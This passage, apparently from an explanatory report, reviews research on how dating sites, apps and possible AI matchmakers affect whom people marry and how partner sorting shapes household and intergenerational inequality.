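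The results differed by population density. In the more densely populated half of states, people who had met their partner online were about nine percentage points less likely to have a same-race partner. The difference disappeared for people whose same-race preference was one standard deviation stronger than average, whether or not they used a race filter.

In the less densely populated states, meeting online made no clear overall difference to the chance of having a same-race partner, but filters mattered. The table shows the estimated change in that chance when someone in these states met a partner online instead of offline. The figures are sums of the study's coefficients.

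| Preference for a same-race partner | Had used a race filter | Had not used one |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −3 points | −5 points |
| One standard deviation stronger | +29 points | −5 points |

The race filter made a large difference only for people who strongly wanted a same-race partner. The effort of searching may explain this. In a city, someone with that preference can meet plenty of suitable people without a filter. In a rural area, they might have to look through hundreds of profiles or settle for someone else, and a filter shows them only the few who qualify. Yet people in dense areas use race filters more. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this is because cities have enough users to leave a good choice of candidates after filtering.

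The 29-point figure is too uncertain to take literally. It comes from 425 relationships among 195 people. About 78% of their partners were of the same race, so adding 29 points to that average would give more than 100%. The survey recorded whether people had ever used a race filter, but not whether they were using one when they met a particular partner or which races they had selected. Comparing one person's relationships with each other also can't account for changes in that person over time. Someone who dated casually at 25 and joined a dating site after a divorce at 40 may have wanted different things. The pattern makes sense, but it needs confirmation in a larger sample.

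People who met their partner online were about five percentage points more likely to have a partner with a college degree, but this did not detectably depend on whether they filtered by education or how much they cared about it.

### Neighboring counties

Ershov and colleagues measured actual use of dating platforms. For 2002 to 2013, they used browsing records from a panel of 45,000 to 100,000 American households a year. For 2017 to 2023, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, they used two panels of smartphone users. They calculated how often the average panel member in each county visited a dating site or opened a dating app, and compared this with outcomes a year later.

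Simply comparing counties can mislead, because a county with many single people will have heavy app use and few married couples even if the apps have no effect. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes dating app use but affects marriages in no other way. Their main instrument was dating app use in counties 20 to 100 kilometers away.

Suppose counties A, B and C lie in a row, and something such as a local advertising campaign makes dating apps popular in A. People in B can now see more profiles, so some of them join, which makes the apps more useful to people in C. If marriage patterns in C then change, and nothing else connects A with C, the apps must have caused the change.

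The study estimated that 10% more use of dating websites lowered the share of couples with the same level of education by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because more wives had more education than their husbands. Website use had no clear effect on the share of same-race couples. For dating apps, 10% more use raised the share of same-race couples by about 0.6 points, with no clear change in sorting by education. Heavier use of websites or apps was associated with fewer couples in which both partners had jobs.

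The method depends on strong assumptions. Neighboring counties share employers, housing markets and migrants, so a change in one county could affect marriages in another even if dating app use stayed the same. The researchers also used the neighbors' income, population, and shares of women and young people as instruments, which makes such a direct effect more likely. The neighbors' share of young people predicted a county's dating site use much more clearly than the neighbors' own dating site use did.

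The instruments were also weak, as Ershov and colleagues acknowledge. Economists often look for a score of at least 10 on a standard test of instrument strength, but the scores were about 3 for the website results on sorting and 2 for the app results. Weak instruments can make estimates unstable and exaggerate small biases. Without the instruments, the estimated effects on same-race and same-education couples were close to zero.

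When the researchers replaced the neighboring counties with randomly chosen ones, the effects on marriage and divorce disappeared. This suggests that being nearby matters, but it doesn't show that dating apps are the reason.

### Why the two studies disagree about race

Hwang and colleagues found that Tinder was associated with fewer same-race marriages, while Ershov and colleagues found that dating apps increased the share of same-race couples. The studies measured different things.

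| | Hwang and colleagues | Ershov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2008–2018 | 2002–2013 for websites, 2017–2023 for apps |
| Exposure | Google searches for each platform, by state | Use of all platforms together, by county |
| Couples | New marriages | All married couples |
| Same-race couples | Fewer with Tinder and eHarmony, more with Match.com and Zoosk | No clear change with websites, more with apps |
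| Same-education couples | Little change | Fewer with websites, no clear change with apps |

Both findings could be correct for their own periods, since the data on apps overlap only in 2017 and 2018. In its first years, Tinder gave many people access to a wide pool with no race filter. Later, people could also use apps such as Hinge that let them filter by race. Combining all the apps would then give a different result from looking at Tinder alone.

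Whether couples are newly married matters more for judging the size of the effects, because a new technology affects new marriages first and most existing couples met years earlier. Suppose one married couple in 25 is newly married. For the share of same-race couples among all married couples to rise by 0.6 points within a year, the share among newlyweds would have to rise by about 15 points (0.6 × 25). A 10% increase in app use is very unlikely to cause that. The estimate would be easier to believe if it reflected many years of heavier use, or if mixed couples had separated or moved away, but the study can't show whether they did.

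A fall in the number of marriages could also have raised the same-race share slightly, because recent marriages are more often mixed than older ones. But newlyweds are such a small part of all married couples that this could explain only a tiny part of the 0.6 points.

Hwang and colleagues' study provides better evidence on race because it looks at new marriages and analyzes each platform separately, though its evidence on Tinder is not strong either. Neither study gives good reason to expect a large change in sorting by education. Ershov and colleagues found that websites reduced it, but Hwang and colleagues found no clear effect for Match.com or eHarmony, the leading sites of that generation.

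### Fewer marriages, or only longer searches

A matchmaking technology can also change how many people marry. Ershov and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in the use of dating websites raised divorces by 0.50% and had no clear effect on marriages. They estimated that a 1% increase in the use of dating apps lowered marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%. Divorces may have fallen because fewer people married.

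The effects differed between groups. Website use by people under 35 increased marriages, while use by older people increased divorces, perhaps because some married people found that they had better alternatives. Apps for LGBTQ+ users slightly increased marriages, probably because those users had few other ways to find partners. Apps designed for serious relationships lowered marriages about as much as apps for casual dating did.

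To explain these results, Ershov and colleagues built a model of a person looking through profiles. Each profile costs some effort to view and more to like. Two people match if they like each other, and only then does each learn how good the match is. They can stop there or keep looking. The value of a match is:

θ = δ + ν

Here δ is the same for everyone, and ν is a random amount that differs between pairs. The spread of ν is the model's "noise", because people can't see ν from a profile. The table shows simulation results when one feature changed and the rest stayed the same.

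| Change | Value of searching | Chance that a given profile leads to a match |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pool | Rises, then falls | Falls |
| Lower search cost | Rises | Falls |
| Less noise | Falls | Falls |

As in other models of search, people become pickier when searching is easier. A larger pool also adds competition. In the basic simulation, each person has ten potential partners, each of whom views one profile. Someone has a one-in-ten chance of being seen by the person they like and a one-in-four chance of being liked if seen, so the chance of being liked back is 2.5%. With 20 people on each side, it drops to 1.25%. Noise creates uncertainty, which makes it more worthwhile to take a chance on someone, because people can walk away from a disappointing match and keep a good one.

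Dating websites enlarged the pool of potential partners and made searching easier, and their long profiles gave users more information about each person. Apps enlarged the pool further and made searching even easier, but gave less information about each person. The researchers think the larger pool and easier searching outweighed the loss of information, so fewer matches became marriages.

The model shows that this explanation is possible but doesn't prove it. It describes the chance of a match per profile, but people also view more profiles when searching takes less effort. Someone who views 100 profiles with a 2% chance of a match on each can expect two matches, while someone who views 300 with a 1% chance can expect three. The simulations also leave out the effect of other users becoming pickier too. The model doesn't include race or education, so it can't explain the study's findings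 on sorting.

Other studies disagree about marriage rates. Hwang and colleagues found that dating platforms had no substantial effect on marriage or divorce between 2008 and 2018. They report that Jung and Lusher (2026) found that Tinder increased divorce and separation but had no effect on overall marriage rates, and that Bellou (2015) found that the spread of broadband from 2000 to 2005 raised marriage rates among young adults. Dating apps may therefore have caused a large fall in marriage, but this is far from established.

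The model suggests that people could be more likely to be liked back with an AI matchmaker than on an app. When a service such as Known proposes two people to each other, both see the proposal, so neither is overlooked among many other profiles. In the basic simulation, this would raise the chance of being liked back from 2.5% to 25%.

### Tinder on campus

Competition on an app can also make dating more unequal. Tinder first spread through American fraternities and sororities, which are college social clubs, because the company recruited members to promote it. Büyükeren and colleagues used this pattern to estimate the app's effects by comparing changes among members with changes among other students at the same college. Their data included about 1.1 million responses from students at some 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019.

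After Tinder's launch, the average number of sexual partners in the past year rose by 0.22 more among members than among other students. The overall average was about 1.5. The table shows how the number of partners changed across the distribution, and its last column gives the increase divided by the share in the whole sample.

| Partners in the past year | Share of all students | Increase among members | Relative increase |
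|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 67.4% | 3.1 points | 5% |
| At least 2 | 26.2% | 3.2 points | 12% |
| At least 3 | 16.0% | 3.4 points | 21% |
| At least 5 | 6.5% | 2.1 points | 32% |
| At least 9 | 1.7% | 0.6 points | 35% |

The relative increase was greatest at the top, and the effects were larger for men. Büyükeren and colleagues compare this to the economics of superstars, in which the most sought-after people gain the most from a larger market. But the share of members with no partner fell by about three percentage points. Dating became more unequal because some students gained much more than others, and there is no sign in the figures that members at the bottom lost out.

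This study probably separates cause from effect more convincingly than the other two American studies from 2026. The sample is very large, members and other students had followed similar trends before the launch, and comparing students within each college removes the effect of campus-wide changes. Students outside the clubs used Tinder too, which could blur the comparison, but the results barely changed when the researchers limited the comparison group to colleges where few students belonged to such clubs.

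This evidence is less informative about marriage. A popular man can have nine partners in a year but only one wife, so inequality in casual dating need not carry over to marriage. Club members were no more likely to live with a partner after Tinder arrived, and they reported neither better nor worse relationships. Büyükeren and colleagues also compared colleges and found that other students became more likely to live with a partner where the clubs were large. Going from the bottom quarter of colleges by Tinder use to the middle was associated with a rise of about two percentage points. That comparison is less precise, but it doesn't suggest that apps keep students from forming stable couples.

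### Which parts of an AI matchmaker work like a filter

No study has measured what AI matchmakers do to marriage patterns, but their features can be compared with those of dating sites and apps. Interviews such as Known's or Joey's work like a set of filters, and a system that learns from users' choices can filter matches even when users set no filters.

An AI matchmaker's interview may reach many more people than filters did, because it asks everyone about their preferences. On dating platforms, users had to find the race or education filter and sometimes pay for it. In Hwang and colleagues' survey, only 23% of online daters had used the race filter and 15% the education filter. If the matchmaker treats a mild preference as a requirement, people who would never have set a filter will get the same results as people who did. In the town with two equally large religions, about 63% of couples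 share a religion if 23% of people insist on it, and about 86% do if the matchmaker treats 60% of people as insisting.

Other features resemble Tinder's wide pool. A matchmaker that draws on everyone in a city, or a personal agent that searches several services at once, can introduce people who would never have met through friends or work. A service that proposes one person at a time may mix groups more than Tinder did, because Tinder users could swipe past anyone who looked unfamiliar. But it will mix groups only if it also proposes people unlike the user.

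Most AI matchmakers will combine the two, collecting more information than the old questionnaires did and requiring less effort than swiping. Experience with race filters suggests that the filtering would matter most for people with strong preferences who live in thinly populated places, especially if the matchmaker can search the whole country. The first services have opened mainly in large cities, where people with strong preferences could already find partners like themselves.

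## How similar partners affect inequality between households

Most couples pool their incomes, so a change in who pairs with whom can make households more or less equal even if nobody's pay changes. Suppose two men earn $30,000 and $90,000 a year, and two women earn the same amounts. If the two high earners marry each other, the households have $180,000 and $60,000. If each high earner marries a low earner, both households have $120,000.

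The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, for complete equality, to 1, if one household has everything. It is the average income gap between two households picked at random, divided by twice the average income. The same household can be picked twice, which counts as a gap of zero. For the sorted couples, the gap is zero half the time and $120,000 the other half, so it averages $60,000. Their average income is $120,000, so the Gini is 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25, compared with 0 for the mixed couples.

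Who pairs with whom affects inequality between households less when women earn less. In the table, all incomes are in thousands of dollars, and the men always earn 30 and 90.

| Women's earnings | Sorted couples | Gini | Mixed couples | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 90 | 60 and 180 | 0.25 | 120 and 120 | 0 |
| 15 and 45 | 45 and 135 | 0.25 | 75 and 105 | 0.08 |
| Nothing | 30 and 90 | 0.25 | 30 and 90 | 0.25 |

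If women earn nothing, who they pair up with doesn't affect inequality between households. But according to Greenwood and colleagues, wives' share of earnings in fairly well-off American households (at the 80th percentile) rose from 16% in 1960 to 34% in 2005.

Most research concerns sorting by education, which predicts earnings only imperfectly. In the imaginary town, half of the 100 men and half of the 100 women are graduates. Suppose 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates earn $90,000, and everyone else earns $30,000.

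| How the town's 100 couples form | Gini |
|---|---|
| At random, so 50 share an education level | 0.188 |
| 70 share an education level | 0.195 |
| All 100 share an education level | 0.206 |
| All 100 share an earnings level | 0.250 |

Even complete sorting by education makes the Gini coefficient only about a tenth higher than random pairing does, because some graduates earn little and some non-graduates earn a lot. Complete sorting by earnings makes it a third higher.

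### Re-pairing couples on paper

To measure the effect in a real population, researchers sort couples into types by the education of each spouse. They then replace the actual share of each type with the share expected under random pairing, keep each type's incomes unchanged, and recalculate the Gini coefficient.

In 2005, for example, 5.3% of American couples consisted of two people with postgraduate education, and their income averaged 2.19 times that of all households. Random pairing would have produced about 1.6%, so the recalculation counts each of these couples as 0.3 of a couple. Couples in which the husband had postgraduate education and the wife had not finished high school made up 0.1%. Random pairing would have produced about 0.9%, so the recalculation counts each of them roughly nine times. This assumes that the many new couples would earn what the few existing ones do, although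 people who marry across such a wide educational gap may be unusual.

Greenwood and colleagues found that random pairing would have lowered the Gini coefficient for all households, including single people, only from 0.430 to 0.420 in 2005 and from 0.342 to 0.334 in 1960.

Greenwood and colleagues first reported a much larger effect. Their 2014 article said that random pairing would have lowered the 2005 figure to 0.34, undoing the whole increase in inequality since 1960. That number was wrong, as was another for the effect of returning to the marriage patterns of 1960. Greenwood, Guner and colleagues (2015) replaced both numbers and apologized to readers in *Corrigendum to Marry Your Like*. But online catalogs of economics research still carry the original abstract with the 0.34 figure, so anyone who reads only the abstract will see an effect about nine times too large.

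Eika, Mogstad and Zafar (2014), in *Educational Assortative Mating and Household Income Inequality*, found a somewhat larger effect. In their data for 2013, the Gini was 0.432, compared with 0.412 under random pairing, a difference of almost 5%. A government could reduce the Gini by about as much by taxing all income at 5% and sharing the proceeds equally among households. The two results are more consistent than they look, because Eika and colleagues studied only married couples, whereas about half of the households in the other study were single people, whose incomes don't change when couples are re-paired.

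### Why sorting explains little of the rise in inequality

The Gini coefficient among American married couples rose from 0.339 in 1962 to 0.432 in 2013. To see how much of this rise came from changes in who marries whom, Eika and colleagues recalculated each year's figure as if people still paired up by education as they had in 1962. The result barely differed from the actual figure in any year. Greenwood and colleagues similarly found that the marriage patterns of 1960 would have lowered the 2005 figure only from 0.430 to 0.429.

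The effect of education on income mattered far more to household inequality than partners' similarity did. Eika and colleagues estimated that the 2013 Gini coefficient would have been about 25% lower if education had raised incomes only as much as it did in 1962. The spread of education reduced inequality. They estimated that with 1962 schooling levels, the 2013 Gini would have been about 12% higher.

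Changes in sorting had little effect on inequality, partly because they differed between groups. In 1962, marriages between two college graduates were nearly five times as common as under random pairing, but by 2013 they were only about twice as common. Among people who had not finished high school, the ratio rose from 1.6 to 7.2. Eika and colleagues calculated that stronger sorting among the least educated raised inequality, and that weaker sorting among graduates offset the increase.

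They found similar trends in Denmark, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, where changes in sorting also had little effect on inequality. Kujundzic (2026) found that people in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa also tend to marry people with the same level of education.

Measuring only broad levels of education can miss much finer sorting. In Norway in 1967, marriages between two law graduates were 73 times as common as they would have been under random pairing, and in 2013 they were 26 times as common. Law and medicine had the highest pay and the strongest sorting. Yet when Eika and colleagues took fields of study into account, sorting still explained little of the change in Norwegian inequality.

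### How the choice of measure changes the trend

Researchers disagree about whether sorting by education has increased, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure it. The next table applies three measures to Greenwood and colleagues' counts of American couples. The first is the ratio of actual to random matches used so far. The odds ratio compares matched couples with mixed ones. In 2005, 24.4% of couples had two graduates, 53.5% had none, 10.6% had only a graduate husband and 11.6% had only a graduate wife, so the odds ratio for graduates was:

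(24.4 × 53.5) ÷ (10.6 × 11.6) ≈ 11

The third measure is the correlation between husbands and wives.

| Measure | Graduates, 1960 | Graduates, 2005 | No high school diploma, 1960 | No high school diploma, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ÷ random | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Odds ratio | 17 | 11 | 8 | 25 |
| Correlation | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

For the same couples, sorting among graduates fell by the first two measures and rose by the third. The ratio to random pairing had to fall as degrees became common. When 36% of wives are graduates, marriages between graduates can be at most 2.8 times as common as under random pairing (1 ÷ 0.36), so a ratio of 4.9 is no longer possible. The correlation could rise simply because the number of graduate wives caught up with the number of graduate husbands. In 1960 there were nearly twice as many graduate husbands as graduate wives, so almost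 half of those husbands would have had a wife without a degree even if every graduate wife had a graduate husband.

The odds ratio avoids both problems. It doesn't change if the number of graduates doubles but they remain just as inclined to marry each other. It suggests that sorting did weaken among graduates, though by less than the ratio to random pairing implies, and that it strengthened among people without a high school diploma.

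But an odds ratio compares only two groups at a time, so with five levels of education there are many ratios to combine. Hoseini (2024), in *Return to Education, Marriage Market, and Income Inequality*, combined them in several ways using American data from 1962 to 2023. One index leveled off after about 1980, while three others kept rising. Imamura, Otani and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Assortativeness*, point out that researchers must also choose whether to give partial credit to couples whose levels of education are similar but not the same. They report that Choi and Kim found stronger sorting among recent generations of Americans when they gave this credit.

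Even a regression can give opposite answers. Greenwood and colleagues also predicted wives' years of schooling from their husbands' and found an ever stronger link. When Eika and colleagues predicted husbands' schooling from their wives' instead, the link weakened over the same decades. The slope of such a regression depends on how widely schooling varies among husbands and among wives:

slope = correlation × (spread among wives ÷ spread among husbands)

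Suppose the correlation between husbands' and wives' schooling stays at 0.6. If schooling varies equally among husbands and wives, the slope is 0.6 whether we predict wives' schooling from husbands' or the reverse. If the standard deviation among husbands then shrinks by a fifth, the slope rises to 0.75 for predicting wives' schooling and falls to 0.48 for predicting husbands'. Something like this happened in the United States, where differences in schooling shrank more among husbands than among wives.

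The trend is also hard to measure because the main American survey changed how it coded education in 1992, and measured sorting jumped that year. Ciscato (2026), in *Trends and Structure of Educational Assortative Mating*, finds a long-run increase in sorting that has slowed considerably since the 1990s. Putting people with only a high school diploma and people without one in a single group partly avoids the coding problem and gives a smaller increase, which Ciscato considers a lower bound.

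Sorting by education probably increased from the 1960s to the 1980s, but it is unclear how much it has changed since. The dispute seems to matter little for the trend in inequality. Greenwood and colleagues effectively held the odds ratios at their 1960 values, Eika and colleagues held the ratios of actual to random pairing at their 1962 values, and both found almost no effect on the trend in the Gini coefficient.

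### Living alone

Marriage patterns have affected inequality more through how many people live without a partner than through how similar partners are. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, single people headed 15% of households in 1960 and 52% in 2005. With the 1960 share, the 2005 Gini coefficient would have been 0.393 instead of 0.430.

Restoring the 1960 share would therefore have nearly four times the effect of random pairing. Eika and colleagues reached a similar result when they added single people to their data. They estimated that the 2013 Gini would have been about 7% lower if people had married as often and as young as in 1962.

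Inequality between households also depends on who stays single. Suppose the four earners all live alone, with incomes of 30, 30, 90 and 90, which gives a Gini of 0.25. Couples share costs, so statisticians often divide a couple's combined income by 1.5 to compare it with a single person's. If only the high earners marry each other, the three households have adjusted incomes of 120, 30 and 30, and the Gini rises to 0.33. If only the low earners marry each other, the adjusted incomes are 40, 90 and 90, and the Gini falls to 0.15. The United States has moved toward the pattern in which high earners are more likely to marry. In Hoseini's data, men at all levels of education married at similar rates in the early 1960s, but the rate has since fallen most among the least educated.

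These calculations assume that single people would form couples much like existing ones. Some single people have low or unstable incomes, which may be why they are single, so the true effect of more marriage could be smaller than calculated. Even so, whether people pair up may matter more for inequality than whom they pair up with. Dating technology could affect both, although researchers disagree about its effect on marriage rates.

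### Earnings after the wedding

Spouses' earnings can also become more alike without any change in who marries whom. Suppose the two high earners have married each other, and so have the two low earners. If the wife in the richer couple stops working, the households earn 90 and 60, and the Gini is 0.10. If she keeps her job, they earn 180 and 60, and the Gini is 0.25.

In *Are power couples driving growing inequality?*, Gonalons-Pons and Schwartz found that newlyweds' earnings in the United States are no more alike than they were in the 1970s. Spouses' earnings have become more alike during marriage because more wives keep working, and this accounts for most of the effect that couples' increasingly similar earnings have had on inequality between households.

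Greenwood and colleagues found that wives' work reduced inequality overall. With the marriage patterns of 1960, the 2005 Gini would have been 0.429 if wives had worked as much as they actually did in 2005, and 0.444 if they had worked as little as in 1960. When more wives work, high-earning couples are more likely to have two large incomes, but many other households also gain a second income. Greenwood and colleagues measured the combined effect, while Gonalons-Pons and Schwartz isolated the effect of spouses' similarity, so their findings can both be right.

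A matchmaker influences only who meets and marries. Much of the similarity in couples' earnings depends on later decisions about jobs and children.

### The Federal Reserve estimate

*Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.* (Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino, 2024) finds a much larger role for sorting, attributing about half of the increase in inequality among married couples between 1980 and 2020 to changes in preferences and the stronger sorting that resulted. The estimate uses the researchers' earlier model, in which people aim their search at particular kinds of partner.

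The researchers divided single people and newlyweds aged 21 to 40 into types by income, education, age, race and skill, which they measured by the average pay in a person's occupation. They counted how often each type married each other type and estimated which preferences would produce those numbers in the model. To calculate inequality, they assigned each type of couple the incomes that such couples had between 2008 and 2019.

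In 1960 and 1980, random pairing would have made no difference to inequality between households. By 2020, the Gini coefficient was about 0.03 higher than it would have been under random pairing. Education and skill each accounted for roughly a third of that difference, income and age for about 15% each, and race for very little. In the earlier data, many men pursued women with little education and low incomes, who they may have expected to stay at home. Later, more men pursued women with similar education to their own. The researchers think these preferences changed mainly because more women went to college and took paid jobs.

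The estimate that sorting explains half of the increase leaves out changes in pay for each kind of couple, because the researchers used recent incomes for every year, including 1960 and 1980. Without those changes, the increase is roughly 0.06, and sorting explains about 0.03 of it. That 0.03 would be about a third of the actual increase of 0.093 that Eika and colleagues reported for 1962 to 2013, although the two studies cover different ages and years.

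The result also conflicts with Cheremukhin and Tutino's own calculation from 2017 data, in which current pairing made households slightly more equal than random pairing by income would have. That calculation considered only income, whereas this one includes education and skill, which may better predict later earnings.

### Online dating did not cause the increase

The researchers found negligible change in preferences and sorting from 2008 to 2021, when online dating became common. They also found a difference of three points, or 0.03, in the Gini between actual and random pairing. In a Bloomberg story, *Online dating lets us look for similar education levels*, Tanzi (2024) misreported this difference as an increase caused by the predominance of apps. Two days before the story appeared, the summary of a post by one of the researchers, Restrepo-Echavarria (2024), *From Dating to Marriage*,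 said that their model "shows minimal changes since 2008".

The stability puzzled Cheremukhin and colleagues, because easier search should have made people more selective. When they simulated a fall in search costs to a third of their former level, selectivity and sorting rose substantially. Since neither had risen in reality, they concluded that search costs had not really fallen. Apps gave people more candidates but did not make them better at evaluating those candidates.

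That explanation is plausible but hard to test. Researchers can infer from marriage counts only how much people value a match relative to how hard it is to find. The counts could look the same if searching became easier while people came to care less about finding a particular kind of partner.

If the explanation is right, AI matchmaking may not follow the same pattern as apps, because an AI matchmaker evaluates candidates for its users, a task that apps left to them. The stability of sorting from 2008 to 2021 is therefore weak evidence that it would stay the same under AI matchmaking.

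### Why the estimates range from almost nothing to half

Eika and colleagues changed only how spouses were matched by education. Ciscato and Weber (2019), in *The role of evolving marital preferences in growing income inequality*, also included age, ethnicity, hourly wages and hours worked. They estimated that the 2017 Gini among married couples would have been 6% lower if marital preferences had stayed as they were in 1971, which accounts for about a quarter of the increase in inequality. Education contributed only modestly. Some of the rest may not come from sorting, because hours and wages partly reflect what couples decide after they marry.

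Hoseini questions the assumption that each type of couple would earn the same whatever the marriage pattern. If graduates' pay rises, for example, they may become more eager to marry each other. An accounting study treats these two changes as separate, because it restores the old marriage pattern but keeps the new pay. Hoseini built a structural model, which is meant to represent why people marry, and fixed the financial gains from marriage at their 1962 level. The Gini coefficient in 2023 would then have been about 0.04 lower, a difference equal to about 40% of the increase since 1962. When Hoseini repeated the usual accounting exercise on the same data, the effect was negligible.

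How much people work may also depend on their partner. Ciscato and Weber report that in a 2016 structural model by Greenwood and co-authors, changes in marriage accounted for 18.6% of the increase in inequality, and for 35.6% when households could adjust how much they worked.

| Study | What the calculation changes | Share of the increase in inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues | Pairing by education | About 1% |
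| Eika and colleagues | Pairing by education | Almost none |
| Ciscato and Weber | Preferences about five traits | About 25% |
| Hoseini | Financial gains from marriage | About 40% |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues | Preferences about five traits, with incomes fixed | About half |

The accounting studies are probably a better guide than Hoseini's estimate to the direct effect of an AI matchmaker. A matchmaker would change who pairs with whom without changing what graduates earn, which is close to what those studies calculate. Hoseini's estimate includes the effects of rising graduate pay, which a matchmaker would not cause. But the accounting studies consider only education and leave out changes in how much people work.

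### How large an effect AI could have

According to Eika and colleagues, the Gini among couples would fall by about 0.02 if all sorting by education disappeared. In the imaginary town, moving from 70 matched couples to 100 raises the Gini about 1.4 times as much as moving from 70 to 50 lowers it. If the same ratio held for the United States, complete sorting by education would raise the Gini by a little less than 0.03.

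Either change would take decades. If one married couple in 25 is newly married each year, about a third of couples will be new after ten years. If half of those met through an AI matchmaker, they would make up a sixth of all couples. Even if both partners in each of those couples had the same level of education, the Gini coefficient would rise by only about 0.005, compared with 0.093 between 1962 and 2013.

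Sorting by earnings could have a much larger effect. Cheremukhin and Tutino calculate that strict pairing within income groups would raise the Gini coefficient by nearly half. Matchmakers are unlikely to come close to that, since people want many things besides money. But an AI matchmaker that asks about jobs and ambitions could predict future earnings better than a degree does, and if users want high earners, it could help high earners find each other.

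A matchmaker that helped more people find partners could reduce inequality between households. In Greenwood and colleagues' figures, the Gini falls by about 0.001 for each percentage-point drop in the share of single households. A five-point drop would therefore offset ten years of the strictest sorting by education, if the new couples were typical. If the service mainly paired high earners who would otherwise have stayed single, inequality would rise.

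## How similar partners affect inequality across generations

Parents pass advantages on to their children, so a change in who pairs with whom can also affect inequality in later generations. If a woman with four more years of schooling than average has a child with a man of average schooling, the parents' average is two years above the population's. If the man has as much schooling as she does, the parents' average is four years above.

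The effect on the child depends on intergenerational persistence, how strongly children's social or economic position follows their parents'. If children keep 40% of their parents' average advantage, the child can expect 0.8 extra years of schooling in the first case and 1.6 in the second. If they keep 90%, the figures are 1.8 and 3.6.

### From one generation to the next

A simple model extends this to a whole population:

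child's position = b × (mother's position + father's position) ÷ 2 + luck

Positions are differences from the population average, b is persistence, and luck has nothing to do with the parents. Let m be the correlation between partners' positions, and V the variance of positions, which is the square of their standard deviation. The variance of couples' averages is then V × (1 + m)/2. If partners' positions are unrelated (m = 0), high and low positions often cancel out, and couples' averages vary only half as much as individuals do. If partners always have the same position (m = 1), nothing cancels out. Writing L for the variance of luck, the variance among the children is:

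b² × V × (1 + m)/2 + L

If b and m stay the same for many generations, V settles at the level where children vary as much as their parents did:

V = L ÷ (1 − b²(1 + m)/2)

The correlation between one parent and a child is then b(1 + m)/2. The parent's own position contributes b/2, and the other parent's similarity to the first adds b × m/2. The table shows the effect of raising m from 0.4 to 0.6.

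| Persistence (b) | Rise in long-run standard deviation | Parent–child correlation | Grandparent–grandchild correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9% | 0.28 → 0.32 | 0.08 → 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.40 → 0.52 |

In this model, the long-run effect of sorting depends heavily on persistence. When b is 0.4, almost 90% of the variation in each generation is new luck, so how parents paired up hardly matters. When b is 0.9, luck accounts for less than half of the variation, and most of the rest comes from differences between couples.

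The full effect also takes several generations to appear. When b is 0.9, the standard deviation rises by about 4% among the first couples' children, 6.5% among their grandchildren and 8% among their great-grandchildren.

### Schooling and the pay of graduates

Kremer (1997), in *How Much does Sorting Increase Inequality?*, calculated that raising the correlation between spouses' schooling from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase the long-run standard deviation of schooling by only 1%. Kremer used essentially the model above and took a b of about 0.4 from American survey data. With that value of b, even a rise in m from 0.1 to 0.9 would increase the standard deviation by less than 4%. For a rise in m from 0.6 to 0.9 to increase it by 10%, b would have to be about 0.78.

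Fernández and Rogerson (2000), in *Sorting and Long-Run Inequality*, agreed that sorting barely changes the spread of schooling but found a much larger effect on incomes. In their model, people either go to college or stop at high school. The table shows their assumptions, based on American data.

| Parents who went to college | Children per couple | Share of children who go to college |
|---|---|---|
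| Both | 2 | 81% |
| One | 2 | 63% |
| Neither | 3 | 30% |

Suppose two couples each have one college-educated partner, and they re-pair so that the two college-educated partners are together. The original couples would have had four children, with about 2.5 going to college on average. The new couples would also send about 2.5 children to college, but out of five, so the share falls from 63% to 50%. Part of the fall comes from the larger families of less educated couples. The rest arises because one college-educated parent raises a child's chance of going to college by 33 percentage points, while a second adds only 18.

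When fewer people have a college education, those who do earn more and everyone else earns less. When m rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in the model, the share of people who go to college falls only from 55% to 52%, but their pay rises from 1.90 to 2.09 times that of other workers. The standard deviation of the logarithm of income, a common measure of inequality, rises by 15%. If pay did not respond to the change in college attendance, it would rise by only about half a percent, much as in Kremer's calculation.

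Sorting could have an even larger effect if families cannot borrow for education. With lower pay, couples who did not go to college might then be able to afford college for only one child instead of two. In this version, the share who go to college falls to 42% and the spread of incomes rises by more than 50%. Fernández and Rogerson chose college costs that produce this outcome, so it is a possibility rather than a forecast.

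The 15% figure is more robust. It drops to about 10% with no differences in family size, and to about 6% if a second college-educated parent helps as much as the first. Under reasonable assumptions about how easily employers can replace college-educated workers with others, it ranges from 11% to 22%. But it assumes that m rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which is a very large increase. A rise of 0.1 would increase the spread of incomes by only about 5%, and a government could offset even that by helping more children from poorer families go to college.

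Higher pay for graduates may in turn increase sorting. Fernández, Guner and Knowles (2001), in *Love and Money*, compared household surveys from 34 countries and found that spouses' schooling is more similar where education brings a larger pay advantage. Sorting could be raising the pay advantage, or a larger pay advantage could be making people more reluctant to marry someone with less education. If both happen, a small increase in sorting caused by a matchmaker could grow over time.

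### What schooling misses

Years of schooling capture only part of what parents pass on. Two people with the same degree may differ in wealth, contacts, ambition or the way they speak. If these differences also affect their children, the link between parents' and children's schooling understates how much status persists across generations.

Suppose an underlying advantage has a correlation of 0.7 between parent and child, and each person's schooling has a correlation of 0.75 with their advantage. The correlation between a parent's and a child's schooling is then 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.39. A researcher who looked only at schooling would expect the correlation between a grandparent's and a grandchild's schooling to be 0.39², or 0.15. But the correlation in underlying advantage falls only to 0.7² = 0.49 over two generations, so the correlation in schooling is 0.75 × 0.49 × 0.75 ≈ 0.28.

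Swedish families show this pattern. The correlation between fathers' and sons' schooling is 0.38. If it shrank by the same factor with each generation, it would be 0.14 for grandfathers and 0.05 for great-grandfathers. *Estimating Intergenerational and Assortative Processes in Extended Family Data* (Collado, Ortuño-Ortín and Stuhler, 2022) reports that an earlier study by Lindahl and co-authors found higher correlations of 0.23 and 0.11.

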